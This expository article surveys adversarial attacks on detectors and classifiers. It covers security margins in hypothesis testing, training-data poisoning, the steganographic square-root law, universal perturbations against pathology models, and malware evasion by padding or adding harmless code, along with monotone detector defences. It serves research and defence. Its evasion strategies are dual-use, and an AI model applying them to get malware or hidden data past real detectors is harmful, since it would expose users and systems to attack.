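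The attacker's problem is to turn one histogram into another as cheaply as possible, which mathematicians have studied since Monge wrote about moving soil in 1781. Picture the distribution of Y as a pile of earth that the attacker must reshape into the distribution of X. Let d(i, j) be the cost of changing value i into value j, and S(i, j) the share of all samples that undergo this change. The earth mover distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

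EMD(Y, X) = min Σ S(i, j) · d(i, j)

where the minimum runs over all plans that start with the distribution of Y and end with that of X.

Barni and Tondi prove that the defender can make both kinds of error fall exponentially to zero as n grows if and only if L is smaller than this distance. They call the distance the security margin, the limit on average distortion below which the two sources stay reliably distinguishable.

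The proof relies on the fact that a long sequence rarely has a histogram far from its source's distribution. The chance that n samples from Y have the histogram P is about 2^(−n·D(P‖Y)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when P equals the distribution of Y. Whatever the attacker does, the defender's best strategy is to accept a sequence as X when its histogram's divergence from X is below about λ. As λ shrinks towards zero, the set of accepted histograms shrinks until it contains little besides X itself. An attacker can then get a sequence accepted only if its histogram starts within earth mover distance L of X.

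If Y is farther away than L, the attack succeeds only when Y happens to produce a very unusual histogram, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n. If Y is within L, its ordinary sequences are already close enough for the attack to succeed.

For Gaussian sources, with the squared size of the change as the cost, the margin has a simple form:

(μ_X − μ_Y)² + (σ_X − σ_Y)²

where μ is a source's mean and σ its standard deviation. The opening example gives 1 + 0 = 1, which matches the last row of the table. If the second source had a standard deviation of 3, the margin would be 5, since the attacker would also have to squeeze the samples together. The same formula holds for any two sources whose distributions have the same shape, such as two Laplacians.

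### Disguising a coin

Suppose coin X is fair, coin Y comes up heads 30% of the time, and an attacker can change some of Y's recorded tosses. To make Y look fair, the attacker has to change at least 20% of all tosses from tails to heads, so that half are heads. The margin is therefore |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.2, and the coins stay distinguishable as long as the attacker can change fewer than 20% of the tosses.

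At a budget of 10%, the attacked sequence has about 40% heads, and the defender can set the threshold at 45%. Both kinds of error are then around 15% after 100 tosses and below 0.1% after 1,000. At a budget of 20%, the attacker can turn two in seven of the tails, chosen at random, into heads. The result is statistically the same as tosses of a fair coin, so a detector that also used the order of the tosses would do no better.

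Random errors of the same size do far less damage. If a faulty recorder flips each toss with probability 0.2, it changes 14% of the tosses from tails to heads but another 6% from heads to tails, so the 30% coin only reaches 38% heads. If a fair coin has to pass for the 30% one instead, random errors don't help, because randomly flipping a fair coin's tosses leaves it fair. Barni and Tondi use a case like this to distinguish security from robustness to noise. A test that tolerates random errors in 20% of tosses may still fail when an attacker chooses which 20% to change.

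### A limit on the largest change

The budget for an image attack usually limits each change rather than the average change. Barni and Tondi extend their result to this case, where the best plan minimises the largest single move. For numbers on a line, matching the lowest values of Y to the lowest values of X and working upwards minimises both the average move and the largest move. The margin is the largest move in that plan.

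The two limits can give very different answers. Suppose X produces the value 10 in 10% of samples and Y produces it in 20%, and both produce 0 otherwise. To make Y look like X, the attacker must change a tenth of the samples from 10 to 0, which is an average change of 1 per sample. But an attacker who may change every sample by up to 9 still loses, because a 10 can be lowered only to 1, and X never produces values between 0 and 10. In the opening example every sample moves by the same amount, so both limits put the breaking point at 1.

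### Corrupted training data

So far both players have known the two distributions. If they have to learn X from a training sequence, the attacker gains something, because the defender's errors vanish more slowly. But Barni and Tondi prove that the margin, the budget below which those errors vanish, stays the same as long as the training sequence is clean and grows in proportion to the test sequence.

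*Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) shows that an attacker who can tamper with the training sequence shrinks the margin. Suppose the defender learns about a fair coin from 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, and the attacker adds 20 tails. The defender knows that 20 of the 120 tosses may be fake but not which ones, and must avoid false alarms whichever they are. If the fakes were heads, the genuine tosses would contain 30 heads in 100. The defender therefore has to accept a 30% coin as possibly genuine, so the attacker can pass one off as the fair coin without changing any test tosses.

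Replacing tosses is cheaper than adding them. If the attacker swaps 10 of the 50 heads for tails, the defender sees 40 heads, has to allow for 10 swaps in the other direction, and again can't rule out 30. With α as the corrupted share of the final training sequence, and p and q as the coins' chances of heads, the margins are:

- fakes added: |p − q| − α/(1 − α)
- tosses replaced: |p − q| − 2α

For these coins, replacing 5% of the training data halves the margin from 0.2 to 0.1, and replacing 10% removes it. (The 2017 paper's text gives this last threshold as |p − q|/4, or 5%, but its general formula gives |p − q|/2.) The factor of 2 arises because the attacker moves the data by α, and the defender has to tolerate another α in case the corruption went the other way.

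### A fixed total

In all these results, the total amount the attacker can change grows with the data. A 20% limit allows 200 flips in 1,000 tosses and 2,000 in 10,000. A fixed total of 200 flips is enough to disguise 1,000 tosses of the 30% coin, but in 10,000 tosses it raises the share of heads only to 32%. If the total is fixed, the defender can always overcome the attack by collecting more data. Similarly, in Sun and Sun's experiment, a limit on each view lets the total change grow with the number of views, while a limit on all twelve together fixes the total.

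Research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files, has a well-known answer to how large the total change can be before the defender notices. The hider changes a "cover", such as a photograph, to carry part of a message. The warden looks for traces of such changes, which is called steganalysis. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) studies what happens when a hider spreads a message over many covers and the warden pools the evidence from all of them. Its example is a criminal who hides data among the pictures on a hard disk. Testing each picture separately would produce so many false alarms that even an innocent person's disk would look suspicious.

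Suppose the warden has a detector that estimates what percentage of each picture's capacity is filled, with an error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points. Averaging over 100 pictures reduces that standard deviation to 0.5 points, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.05 points. A hider who wants to stay within one standard deviation can fill 100 pictures to an average of 0.5%, which adds up to half a picture's capacity. With 10,000 pictures, the limit is an average of 0.05%, or five pictures' capacity in total. The hider therefore needs a hundred times as many pictures to hide ten times as much data. The square-root law states this relationship generally: the payload that escapes pooled detection grows with the square root of the number of covers.

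Ker tested this on a collection of 14,000 photographs, in batches of up to 4,000, with a method that overwrites the lowest bit of pixel values. Pooled detection was still poor, on the verge of becoming reliable, in these three cases:

| Pictures in the batch | Average fill | Total payload, in full pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The payload grows tenfold when the batch grows a hundredfold, as the law predicts. At each of these fill levels, detection became reliable with a few times as many pictures.

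The hider's best way to spread the message depends on how the warden combines the estimates from the pictures. If the warden counts the pictures whose estimate is above zero, the hider does best to fill a few pictures completely, because each picture counts only once however high its estimate is. If the warden averages the estimates, it makes no difference how the message is spread. Against a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how likely the full set of estimates is if something is hidden and if nothing is, Ker found that the hider should concentrate a larger message in a few pictures but spread a very small one over all of them.

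Averaging also depends on the detector rarely making very large errors. On Ker's photographs the errors had such heavy tails that, in theory, the safe payload against averaging grows with about the 0.62 power of the number of pictures. Against the other two rules, it still grows with the square root.

The law also applies within a single file. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* argues that, under the right conditions, the amount of data that can be safely hidden in one file should grow with the square root of its size. An image with four times as many pixels could then safely hide about twice as much data.

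The square root law fails if the hider can imitate the source of covers perfectly. The hidden message then leaves no statistical trace, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the number of covers. The hider is then like an attacker whose budget has reached the security margin. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers perfect imitation unlikely for digital media, because neither side knows the source exactly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) is more sceptical of the law, and notes that models differ on it largely because they make different assumptions about which hiding methods are realistic.

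### What changes with a trained network

Barni and Tondi's theorem assumes known sources, independent samples and a defender who plays optimally. Image classifiers fall short on all three.

Learning a source from examples works for a coin, which has two possible values, but the defender's rule includes a correction for limited data that grows with the number of possible values, |𝒳|. For n samples, the correction is |𝒳| · log₂(n + 1)/n. With 1,000 samples, it is 0.02 bits for a coin and about 2.6 bits for a single 8-bit pixel, which is enough to hide most differences between sources. If each sample is a whole colour image 224 pixels square, |𝒳| has more than 360,000 digits. Any training set contains only a minute fraction of those possible images, so a network has to generalise from that fraction, and the theorem does not guarantee that it generalises correctly for altered images.

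Even a small mismatch can ruin a pooled decision. Ker's detector had a bias of only 0.00018 on the main test photographs, but often 0.005 or more on other kinds of picture. To a warden who pools, a bias of 0.005 looks the same as a hider who fills every picture to 0.5%. With 1,000 pictures and a threshold low enough to catch half of the hiders who fill theirs to 0.3%, more than half of the innocent collections with that bias would be flagged. Adding pictures reduces the noise that hid the bias but doesn't reduce the bias itself. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), which uses deep-learning detectors, likewise finds the square-root law "not usable as it is", because a smooth picture can hide far less than a richly textured one.

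Samples are not independent when they share something. Twelve views of one chair all show the same object, and neighbouring video frames are nearly the same picture. Suppose the noise in any two samples of the opening example has a correlation of 0.1. With a shift of 0.5 and a hundred samples, the error is then 22%, compared with 0.6% for independent samples, and more data cannot bring it below 21%.

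An attacker can also create dependence deliberately by choosing each change based on the other samples. This doesn't always help much. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that, when the attacker corrupts a share of the samples, seeing all the data first helps no more than corrupting a slightly larger share. The size of the defender's memory matters more. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies an attacker who picks each sample's distribution after seeing the earlier ones, against a defender whose memory has a fixed number of states. Some error remains even with unlimited data, and only more memory reduces it.

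The least realistic assumption is probably that the detector is optimal. The security margin is the most that any detector could withstand, and a particular detector may fail well below it. Turning photographs of pandas into a convincing collection of gibbon photographs would take large, visible changes, but changes too faint to see were enough to fool GoogLeNet. People could still see the panda, so the information was in the image, but the network didn't use it properly.

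Pooling many images doesn't automatically protect a system when every input can be changed a little. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, attacked tests that judge whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Some of these tests use a trained network to measure how similar two images are. Given a set of cat pictures and a set of dog pictures, the tests correctly reported a difference. Xu and colleagues then slightly changed every picture in one set to reduce the tests' measures of difference, and the tests classified both sets as coming from the same distribution. To a person, the altered pictures look nearly the same as the originals.

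Xu and colleagues also derive a bound implying that the attack's effect on one common measure of difference fades as the sets grow. This can't hold in general, because in the opening example, shifting every sample by 1 removes the entire difference between the sources at any sample size.

Combining several of these tests sometimes helped against an attack aimed at one of them, but almost always failed against an attack on all of them at once. Training the similarity measure on attacked sets worked better, significantly improving the test's ability to detect the difference under attack.

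## How do attacks fare against classifiers that judge a whole bag of instances?

A microscope slide scanned at full resolution can contain billions of pixels, far more than an image classifier can process at once, so laboratories cut the scan into thousands of small patches. The medical record usually states whether the patient had a tumour, but not which patches show it. Multiple-instance learning therefore trains on the label of the whole slide (the bag) and doesn't need labels for the patches (the instances).

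The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. If 1 means positive and 0 means negative, the label of a bag with n instances is

y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

Dietterich and colleagues introduced the idea of classifying whole bags in 1997 to predict which molecules work as drugs. Each molecule is a bag of the shapes it can fold into, and it works if any one of them fits the target. A surveillance video can also be treated as a bag of short clips, and a phone app as a bag of permissions, function calls and web addresses.

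As with any alarm that depends on the highest score, an attacker must disguise every tumour patch to hide a tumour but needs only one convincing fake to cause a false alarm. A trained classifier, however, doesn't have the labels y₁ to yₙ. It learns its own scores for the instances and pools them by some rule, and the attacker's task depends on that rule.

### Four pooling rules

Suppose a network gives instance j a score sⱼ, where positive scores favour "tumour", and calls the slide positive if the pooled score is above zero. There are four common ways to pool:

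- sum: s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ
- mean: the sum divided by n
- maximum: the largest sⱼ
- attention: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, where the weights aⱼ are positive and add up to 1

The network learns the attention weights. A small extra network gives each instance a number uⱼ, and the weight is

aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ))

*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which averages the instances' feature vectors with these weights and passes the result to a final classifier, called the head. The other three rules can also pool feature vectors, one feature at a time.

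Suppose a slide has 100 patches and is classified as tumour when its combined score is above zero. Three patches show tumour and score 5, 4 and 4, and the other 97 score −0.1 each. The sum is 3.3, the mean is 0.033 and the maximum is 5, so all three rules give the right answer. An attacker who can lower every patch's score by 0.04 makes the sum and the mean negative. To make the maximum negative, the same attacker would have to lower all three tumour patches below zero, including the strongest by more than 5. An attacker who can change only one patch, but by a large amount, can make the sum negative by lowering any patch by more than 3.3, even one with no tumour in it. This attacker can't make the maximum negative, because a second tumour patch still scores at least 4.

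False alarms, by contrast, are easier to cause when the classifier takes the maximum patch score than when it sums the scores. If all 100 patches of a healthy slide score −0.1, an attacker who alters one patch has to raise its score by more than 10 to make the sum positive, but by just over 0.1 to make the maximum positive.

With attention, an attacker can change both the patches' scores and their weights. A patch with 1% of the weight has little influence, but raising its uⱼ by 4.6 gives it half of the total. The patch that already has the most weight may not matter much to the prediction, even though it is the most obvious target. Li and Su (2026) found in *GCE-MIL* that removing the patches selected by attention barely changed the predictions for whole slides. Chraki and colleagues likewise warn that attention can focus on irrelevant regions. Removing a patch is a milder test than attacking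 it, though, because a removed patch can't take weight from the others.

### The same noise on every instance

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked five neural networks, most of which use attention pooling. They used a single perturbation per bag, added to every instance, so the attack can be applied to bags of any size and the attacker doesn't need to know which instances are positive.

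Their first attack makes a separate perturbation for each bag. At each step it computes g, the direction in which the probability of the wrong label rises fastest relative to that of the current label. It then adds

(gap between the two probabilities) · g / ‖g‖²

to the perturbation. If the network were linear in a single input, this would be the shortest step that closes the gap. The attack stops when the label flips or after ten steps. Because every instance in the bag has its own gradient, Zhang and colleagues had to merge them, and they tried both averaging them all and using only the gradient of the most-attended instance.

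The second attack looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on every bag in the dataset. It goes through the bags in turn, runs the first attack on each one that the current pattern doesn't fool, and adds the result to the pattern. After each addition, it shrinks the pattern back to the allowed size. It stops once the pattern fools half the bags, or after 50 passes.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues filled bags with handwritten digits and called a bag positive if it contained a 9. Without an attack, the networks classified 95 to 97% of the bags correctly. They also used two sets of surveillance videos, ShanghaiTech and UCF-Crime, in which the networks had to recognise abnormal events. The table gives the range of accuracy losses across the five networks, in percentage points.

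| Perturbation | Digits | ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4 to 10 | no test | no test |
| Made for one bag, averaged gradients | 22 to 50 | 35 to 63 | 49 to 70 |
| Made for one bag, most-attended instance | 21 to 36 | 36 to 62 | 47 to 69 |
| Made for all bags, averaged gradients | 2 to 32 | 38 to 45 | 50 to 53 |
| Made for all bags, most-attended instance | 2 to 14 | 40 to 44 | 49 to 53 |

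A loss of 50 points leaves a network at best about as accurate as guessing, which would get roughly half of the digit bags right. The network with the largest loss found 94% of the bags with a 9 before the attack and 27% under attack.

On digits, when the perturbation was made for one bag, averaging the gradients of all the instances worked better against all five networks than using only the gradient of the most-attended instance. This makes sense because the same noise is added to every instance, so its total effect is the sum of its effects on each one. The gradient of a single instance leaves out the effect on the others.

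The video results look worse for the defender, at a budget of 0.01 compared with 0.2 for the digits, but they are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured them on the training data, where accuracy started at 98 to 100%. They also extracted features from the videos with another network, I3D, and appear to have perturbed those features rather than the videos themselves. A real attacker would have to find changes to the footage that shift the features in the same way. The video results also lack a comparison with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from the design of the perturbation.

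The attack was much less effective on bags of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The averaged version lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points, while random noise lowered it by up to 12 and did slightly more harm than the attack on one network. The networks were right only 62 to 70% of the time before the attack, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The attack also ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might well do more damage.

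The universal patterns often worked on networks they weren't made on. One pattern, made on an attention network, also worked against older methods that don't use neural networks. It cut the accuracy of one of them, AEMI, from 80% to 38% on a set of drug molecules. Two others, BAMIC and ELDB, usually lost less than ten percentage points. Both compare whole bags by distance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the perturbation sometimes leaves those comparisons unchanged. Adding a small share of attacked bags to the training data made the networks considerably more robust, but their accuracy under attack was still lower than their accuracy without an attack.

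The study doesn't test the same kind of network on one digit at a time with the same budget, so it shows that bag classifiers are vulnerable but not whether they are more or less vulnerable than single-input classifiers.

### How much can one pattern do?

Having to use the same noise on every patch seems like a serious handicap for an attacker, because noise that makes one patch look healthy might do nothing to the next, or make it look more like a tumour.

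Having to use one perturbation for many images is a small handicap against ordinary image classifiers. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) assigned a random target class to each image in a batch, then searched for one perturbation that would make a standard 1,000-class network classify every image as its target. With images 224 pixels square, the search succeeded on entire batches of up to about 160 images after 200 steps. Hiding the positive instances in a bag should be easier, because they all need to go to the same class.

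Fort explains this with a rough estimate, which assumes that N regions surround each image within the attacker's reach and that each region belongs to one of C classes. A random perturbation moves one image into its target class with probability 1/C, and all n images into their target classes with probability (1/C)ⁿ. For at least one perturbation to work on all n images, N must be about Cⁿ. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions around each image, which suggests how finely the network divides the space of possible images.

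The perturbations were larger than the usual 8/255, so many of them would be visible. At higher resolution, the attacker could control more images at once with a smaller maximum change to each pixel. This is a concern for pathology, where images have many pixels.

### Tumours on slides

Most attacks in pathology have targeted single patches. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, trained a network to detect tumour cells in patches of breast tissue, with 89% accuracy. Perturbations made for individual patches fooled it every time, even when no pixel value changed by more than the smallest step an image file can store. They then made one universal perturbation from the tumour patches in the training set. When they added it to 376 new tumour patches that the network had classified correctly, the network labelled 319 of them (84.8%) "no tumour". A pathologist who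 looked at 20 tumour patches with and without perturbations made for each patch did equally well on both versions.

The patches on a slide share the same tissue, stain and scanner, so the pattern is likely to succeed or fail on many of them together. If it instead fooled each tumour patch independently with probability 0.848, it would hide all of them on 19% of slides with ten tumour patches and on about 0.03% of slides with fifty, and maximum pooling would protect a patient with a large tumour almost perfectly. Under the maximum rule, a patch classifier with 89% accuracy would also flag practically every healthy slide, because a few of the thousands of patches would always give a false positive. The defender would have to raise the threshold a long way, which would make tumour patches easier to hide.

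Many pathology systems now share another weak point. They turn each patch into features with a foundation model, a large network trained on millions of slides, and their developers train only the last step themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, made a single noise pattern that pushes a foundation model's features for a patch as far as possible from their original direction. They optimised it on one model, UNI2-h, but it also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on six other foundation models. On tumour patches from a dataset not used to make the pattern, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points. The pattern also lowered the accuracy of two networks of an older design, one of them from 93% to 47% on another dataset. The limit on the noise was generous, allowing changes of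 up to 20 of a pixel's 255 steps.

All of these tests used single patches. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), the preprint of the same study, predicts that any whole-slide model that depends on the damaged features "will inevitably degrade as well". That is plausible because the same noise damages the features of every patch, but the size of the effect would depend on the pooling rule.

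Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, came closer to answering the question. They trained networks to distinguish subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer without labels for individual patches, and tested each task on 249 new patients. They measured the networks' performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

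| Network and task | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, kidney | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer, kidney | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Convolutional network, stomach | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The zero in the last row means that the network ranked the cases in exactly the wrong order. If the attack had only made its rankings random, it would have scored around 0.5. Pooling may have contributed. If an attack pushes most of a patient's patches the wrong way, they outweigh the few that escaped when the patches are combined, just as a majority vote does worse than a single judge when each judge is wrong more than half the time.

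Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, are inherently more robust than convolutional networks, but their data support this only for very small perturbations. On single kidney patches, the strong attack, with a budget of 0.0015, succeeded 50% of the time against the convolutional network and 14% against the transformer. At a budget of 0.1, the rates were 64% and 61%. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is less than half the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, so saving the attacked image in that format would erase the perturbation.

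A test on whole slides of prostate tissue found much less damage. Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, connected the patches of each slide into a graph and graded the cancer from the whole graph. Accuracy was 81.3% without an attack, 78.6% when they attacked a tenth of the slides, and 77.9% when they attacked half. Oddly, attacking five times as many slides did little extra harm. They also made the perturbations with the one-step fast gradient sign method on a separate network trained on everyday photographs, so the result is little evidence of how the grading system would fare if attacked directly.

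### Adding harmless content

In many systems, an attacker can add new instances to the bag more easily than change existing ones. A spammer can put extra words at the end of an email, and a malware author can add code that never runs. Removing or rewriting the malicious code is riskier because the malware might stop working.

Suppose a detector gives one malicious feature a score of 5 and each harmless feature a score of −1. The attacker keeps the malicious feature and adds harmless ones:

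| Harmless features added | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | −95 | −0.94 | 5 |

Six additions are enough to beat the sum and the mean, while no number of them changes the maximum.

Spammers' version of this is the "good word" attack. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described getting spam past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lists several successors. Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF files and lowered a detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Liang and colleagues got phishing pages past the filter Chrome used at the time, by adding features associated with harmless pages.

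In 2008, Jorgensen and colleagues used multiple-instance learning to defend against good-word attacks. They treated each email as a bag of text segments, so that good words added to one segment shouldn't affect the score of another. Herzog and colleagues point out that a spammer can still add good words to the segment that contains the spam.

Peters and Farhat (2023) show in *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* that attention pooling can fail badly against padding, even though the network should be able to learn to ignore it. They turned malware files into greyscale pictures, with one pixel per byte, and classified them into nine families. They cut each full picture into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, about 12 per file on average, and pooled the patches with attention. The usual method shrinks the whole picture to that size. The attack appended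 useless data until each file had 100 million bytes, or about 2,000 patches.

| Classifier | No padding | Padding with zeros | Padding with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shrunken picture | 96.3% | 22.8% | 4.3% |
| Bag of patches, top 12 by attention | 97.3% | 94.0% | 84.5% |

Before pooling was limited to the 12 patches with the highest attention, the bag classifier got only 3 to 5% of padded files right, no better than the classifier that used the shrunken picture. The network had correctly learned to give the noise little weight, about 0.0003 per patch. But 2,000 such patches add up to 60% of the total weight, and in some files the noise received more than 80%.

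Good training isn't enough here because the weights are exponential and the attacker can always add more padding. If the one useful patch has u = 5 and each padding patch has u = 0, the useful patch gets as much weight as 148 padding patches (e⁵ ≈ 148). It therefore has half the total weight when there are 148 padding patches and 7% when there are 2,000. To keep half the weight against 2,000, it would need u = 7.6.

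Keeping only the 12 patches with the most attention stops this attack, because low-attention patches no longer count, however many there are. But if an attacker adds 12 patches that attract more attention than the real malware, the classifier uses only those and ignores the malware. Peters and Farhat tested only padding made of zeros or random noise, and they expect their method to struggle with padding taken from harmless programs or other malware families.

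### Malware detectors that add without saying so

Herzog and colleagues show that many malware detectors are bag classifiers with sum pooling, although they look like single-input classifiers. These detectors inspect an Android app without running it. They extract a list of text strings, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls, and compare the list with a fixed vocabulary, typically of 10,000 strings. The classifier's input is a vector x with a 1 for each vocabulary string the app contains and a 0 for each one it lacks.

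The first layer of a neural network multiplies x by a matrix W. Since x has only ones and zeros, the product is the sum of the columns of W that belong to the app's strings:

Wx = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ

where w₁ to wₖ are the columns for the k vocabulary strings in the app. Each string therefore has its own learned vector, and the network adds them up. In a linear detector the vectors are single numbers, as in the example with 5 and −1. Herzog and colleagues checked this by converting a trained detector, DeepDrebin, into an explicit bag model with sum pooling. Without any retraining, it gave exactly the same results. (Detectors based on decision trees also judge a set of strings, but they test strings individually and don't add them.)

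Added code can defeat such a network in two ways. Harmless strings with negative numbers can cancel the malware signals, or they can raise other signals that the network associates with harmless apps until these outweigh the evidence of malware. In DeepDrebin, a typical malware signal was active in 28% of apps before the attack and 13% after it.

Maximum pooling prevents the cancelling. If S is the set of strings in the app, o the set of strings the attacker adds, and r(S) the pooled vector, then for every feature

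r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

With maximum pooling, adding instances to a bag cannot lower any pooled feature. But an ordinary head gives some features negative weights when it computes the score, so an attacker can lower the score by adding instances that raise those features. Maximum pooling therefore doesn't protect a detector by itself, even though it looked perfect in the example, where each instance had a single score and there was no head.

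The remaining step is to make the head monotone, meaning that its output never falls when one of its inputs rises. Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, uses the simplest such head, a weighted sum with no negative weights. An attacker therefore can't lower the malware score by adding strings, whatever they are and however many. MalSets also replaces the fixed vocabulary with a general text encoder, which turns any string into a vector. It needs to handle strings that first appeared after training, since 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year.

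### Five attackers and 224,965 apps

The apps came from Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2024. An app counted as malware if at least two scanners on the VirusTotal service flagged it, and about one in ten were. Herzog and colleagues trained every detector on the apps from 2021, gave it the correct labels of 400 further apps each month, and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022.

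The attackers added pieces of code from harmless apps, called organs, to malicious ones. They had a stock of 33,280 organs and could add up to 100 to an app. Herzog and colleagues used the known effect of each organ on an app's strings and didn't rebuild the apps. There were five attackers:

- Blind random adds organs at random, without knowing which strings the detector uses.
- Informed random chooses at random among organs that add something the detector can notice.
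- EvadeDroid queries the detector and keeps an organ only if it lowers the score.
- AdvDroidZero also queries the detector, with a search that learns which kinds of change work.
- APG has white-box access and always adds the organ that lowers the score most.

The next table shows the percentage of previously detected malware that each attacker got past the detector. The last column shows the detector's F1 score, out of 100, without an attack. F1 combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that the detector flags.

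| Detector | Blind random | Informed random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | APG | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 49.5 | 76.8 | 99.4 | 30.2 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Bag model, sum | 66.1 | 97.1 | 95.9 | 61.1 | 99.9 | 40.9 |
| Bag model, maximum | 48.5 | 77.4 | 95.5 | 76.2 | 99.5 | 45.7 |
| Bag model, maximum, any string | 46.9 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 31.7 | 96.5 | 48.1 |
| MalSets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.4 |
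| MalSets with sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 |

Replacing the sum with the maximum hardly affects the white-box attacker, who still succeeds 99.5% of the time, and it raises AdvDroidZero's success rate. The monotone head reduces every success rate to zero.

The last row is perhaps the most informative. Sum pooling is just as safe as maximum pooling in this design because the network that processes each string can't output negative numbers, so adding strings can't lower the sum. The detector is protected because no part of it allows added content to lower the score. Maximum pooling improves F1 by about two points, probably because many weak signals can no longer add up to look like one strong signal.

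The zeros for the monotone detectors follow from the mathematics and hold for any number of additions, which is unusual for a certificate. The experiment was needed to find out how well such detectors work when nobody attacks them. A detector that flags every app can't be evaded either, but with malware at 9.5% of the test apps, its F1 would be about 17. One earlier monotone design, which requires every weight of DeepDrebin to be positive or zero, scored 13.1, worse than flagging everything. A monotone version of a popular tree-based detector scored 23.9.

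MalSets had an F1 of 38.4, which is higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison but a fifth lower than the same model without the monotone head. It loses this fifth because it ignores all evidence that an app is harmless. An F1 of 38.4 is still low. If MalSets produced as many false positives as false negatives, it would miss about six in ten malicious apps. The evasion rate doesn't count these apps because they get through without an attack.

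Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much malware arrives with added code. In another test by Herzog and colleagues, the white-box attacker modified every malicious app, and the detectors could learn from the modified apps that analysts labelled each month. The best model without a monotone head fell from 48.1 to 36.7, slightly below MalSets. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding organs until the model was no longer uncertain enough about the app for analysts to check it.

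### What a score that can't fall leaves open

The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues exclude attackers who remove strings or obfuscate them, for example by encrypting a web address to hide it from the detector, though both are feasible. Maximum pooling may make removal more effective, because a single string determines each pooled feature. If the attacker in the earlier example removes the feature that scores 5, the maximum drops to −1.

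Any monotone detector will also miss some malware unless it flags harmless apps too. If a harmless app contains all the strings of a malicious one and a few more, the harmless app must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector can use only 10,000 strings, and 3% when it can use any string.

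The same rule makes false alarms easy to provoke. Anyone who can get one suspicious string into a harmless app raises the app's score, and its developer can't lower the score by adding evidence of good behaviour. A saboteur could put such a string into a software library that many apps use. If these apps were then mislabelled in the training data, they could also corrupt the detector. Herzog and colleagues leave defences against this to future work.

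Large bags cause false alarms even without an attacker. Suppose a detector flags an app whenever any one string crosses a threshold, and harmless strings sometimes cross it, independently of each other. The median app in Hypercube has 199 strings. To flag only 1% of harmless apps of that size, the detector can misjudge no more than one string in 20,000. The largest app has 36,265 strings, and at the same threshold a harmless app of that size would have an 84% chance of being flagged.

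## Does voting over many altered copies of one input stop an attack?

A defender with only one photograph can make more inputs from it by flipping one copy, blurring another and adding random noise to a third. The defender then runs a classifier on each copy and takes a vote. Engineers call this test-time augmentation.

Unlike separate views of an object, altered copies of one input all inherit the attacker's perturbation, so counting their votes can't certify the decision. The vote helps only if flipping, blurring or adding noise disrupts the perturbation in most copies and still leaves the image recognisable. Adding more copies makes the vote more likely to return the answer that the altered copies most often produce, even if that answer is wrong.

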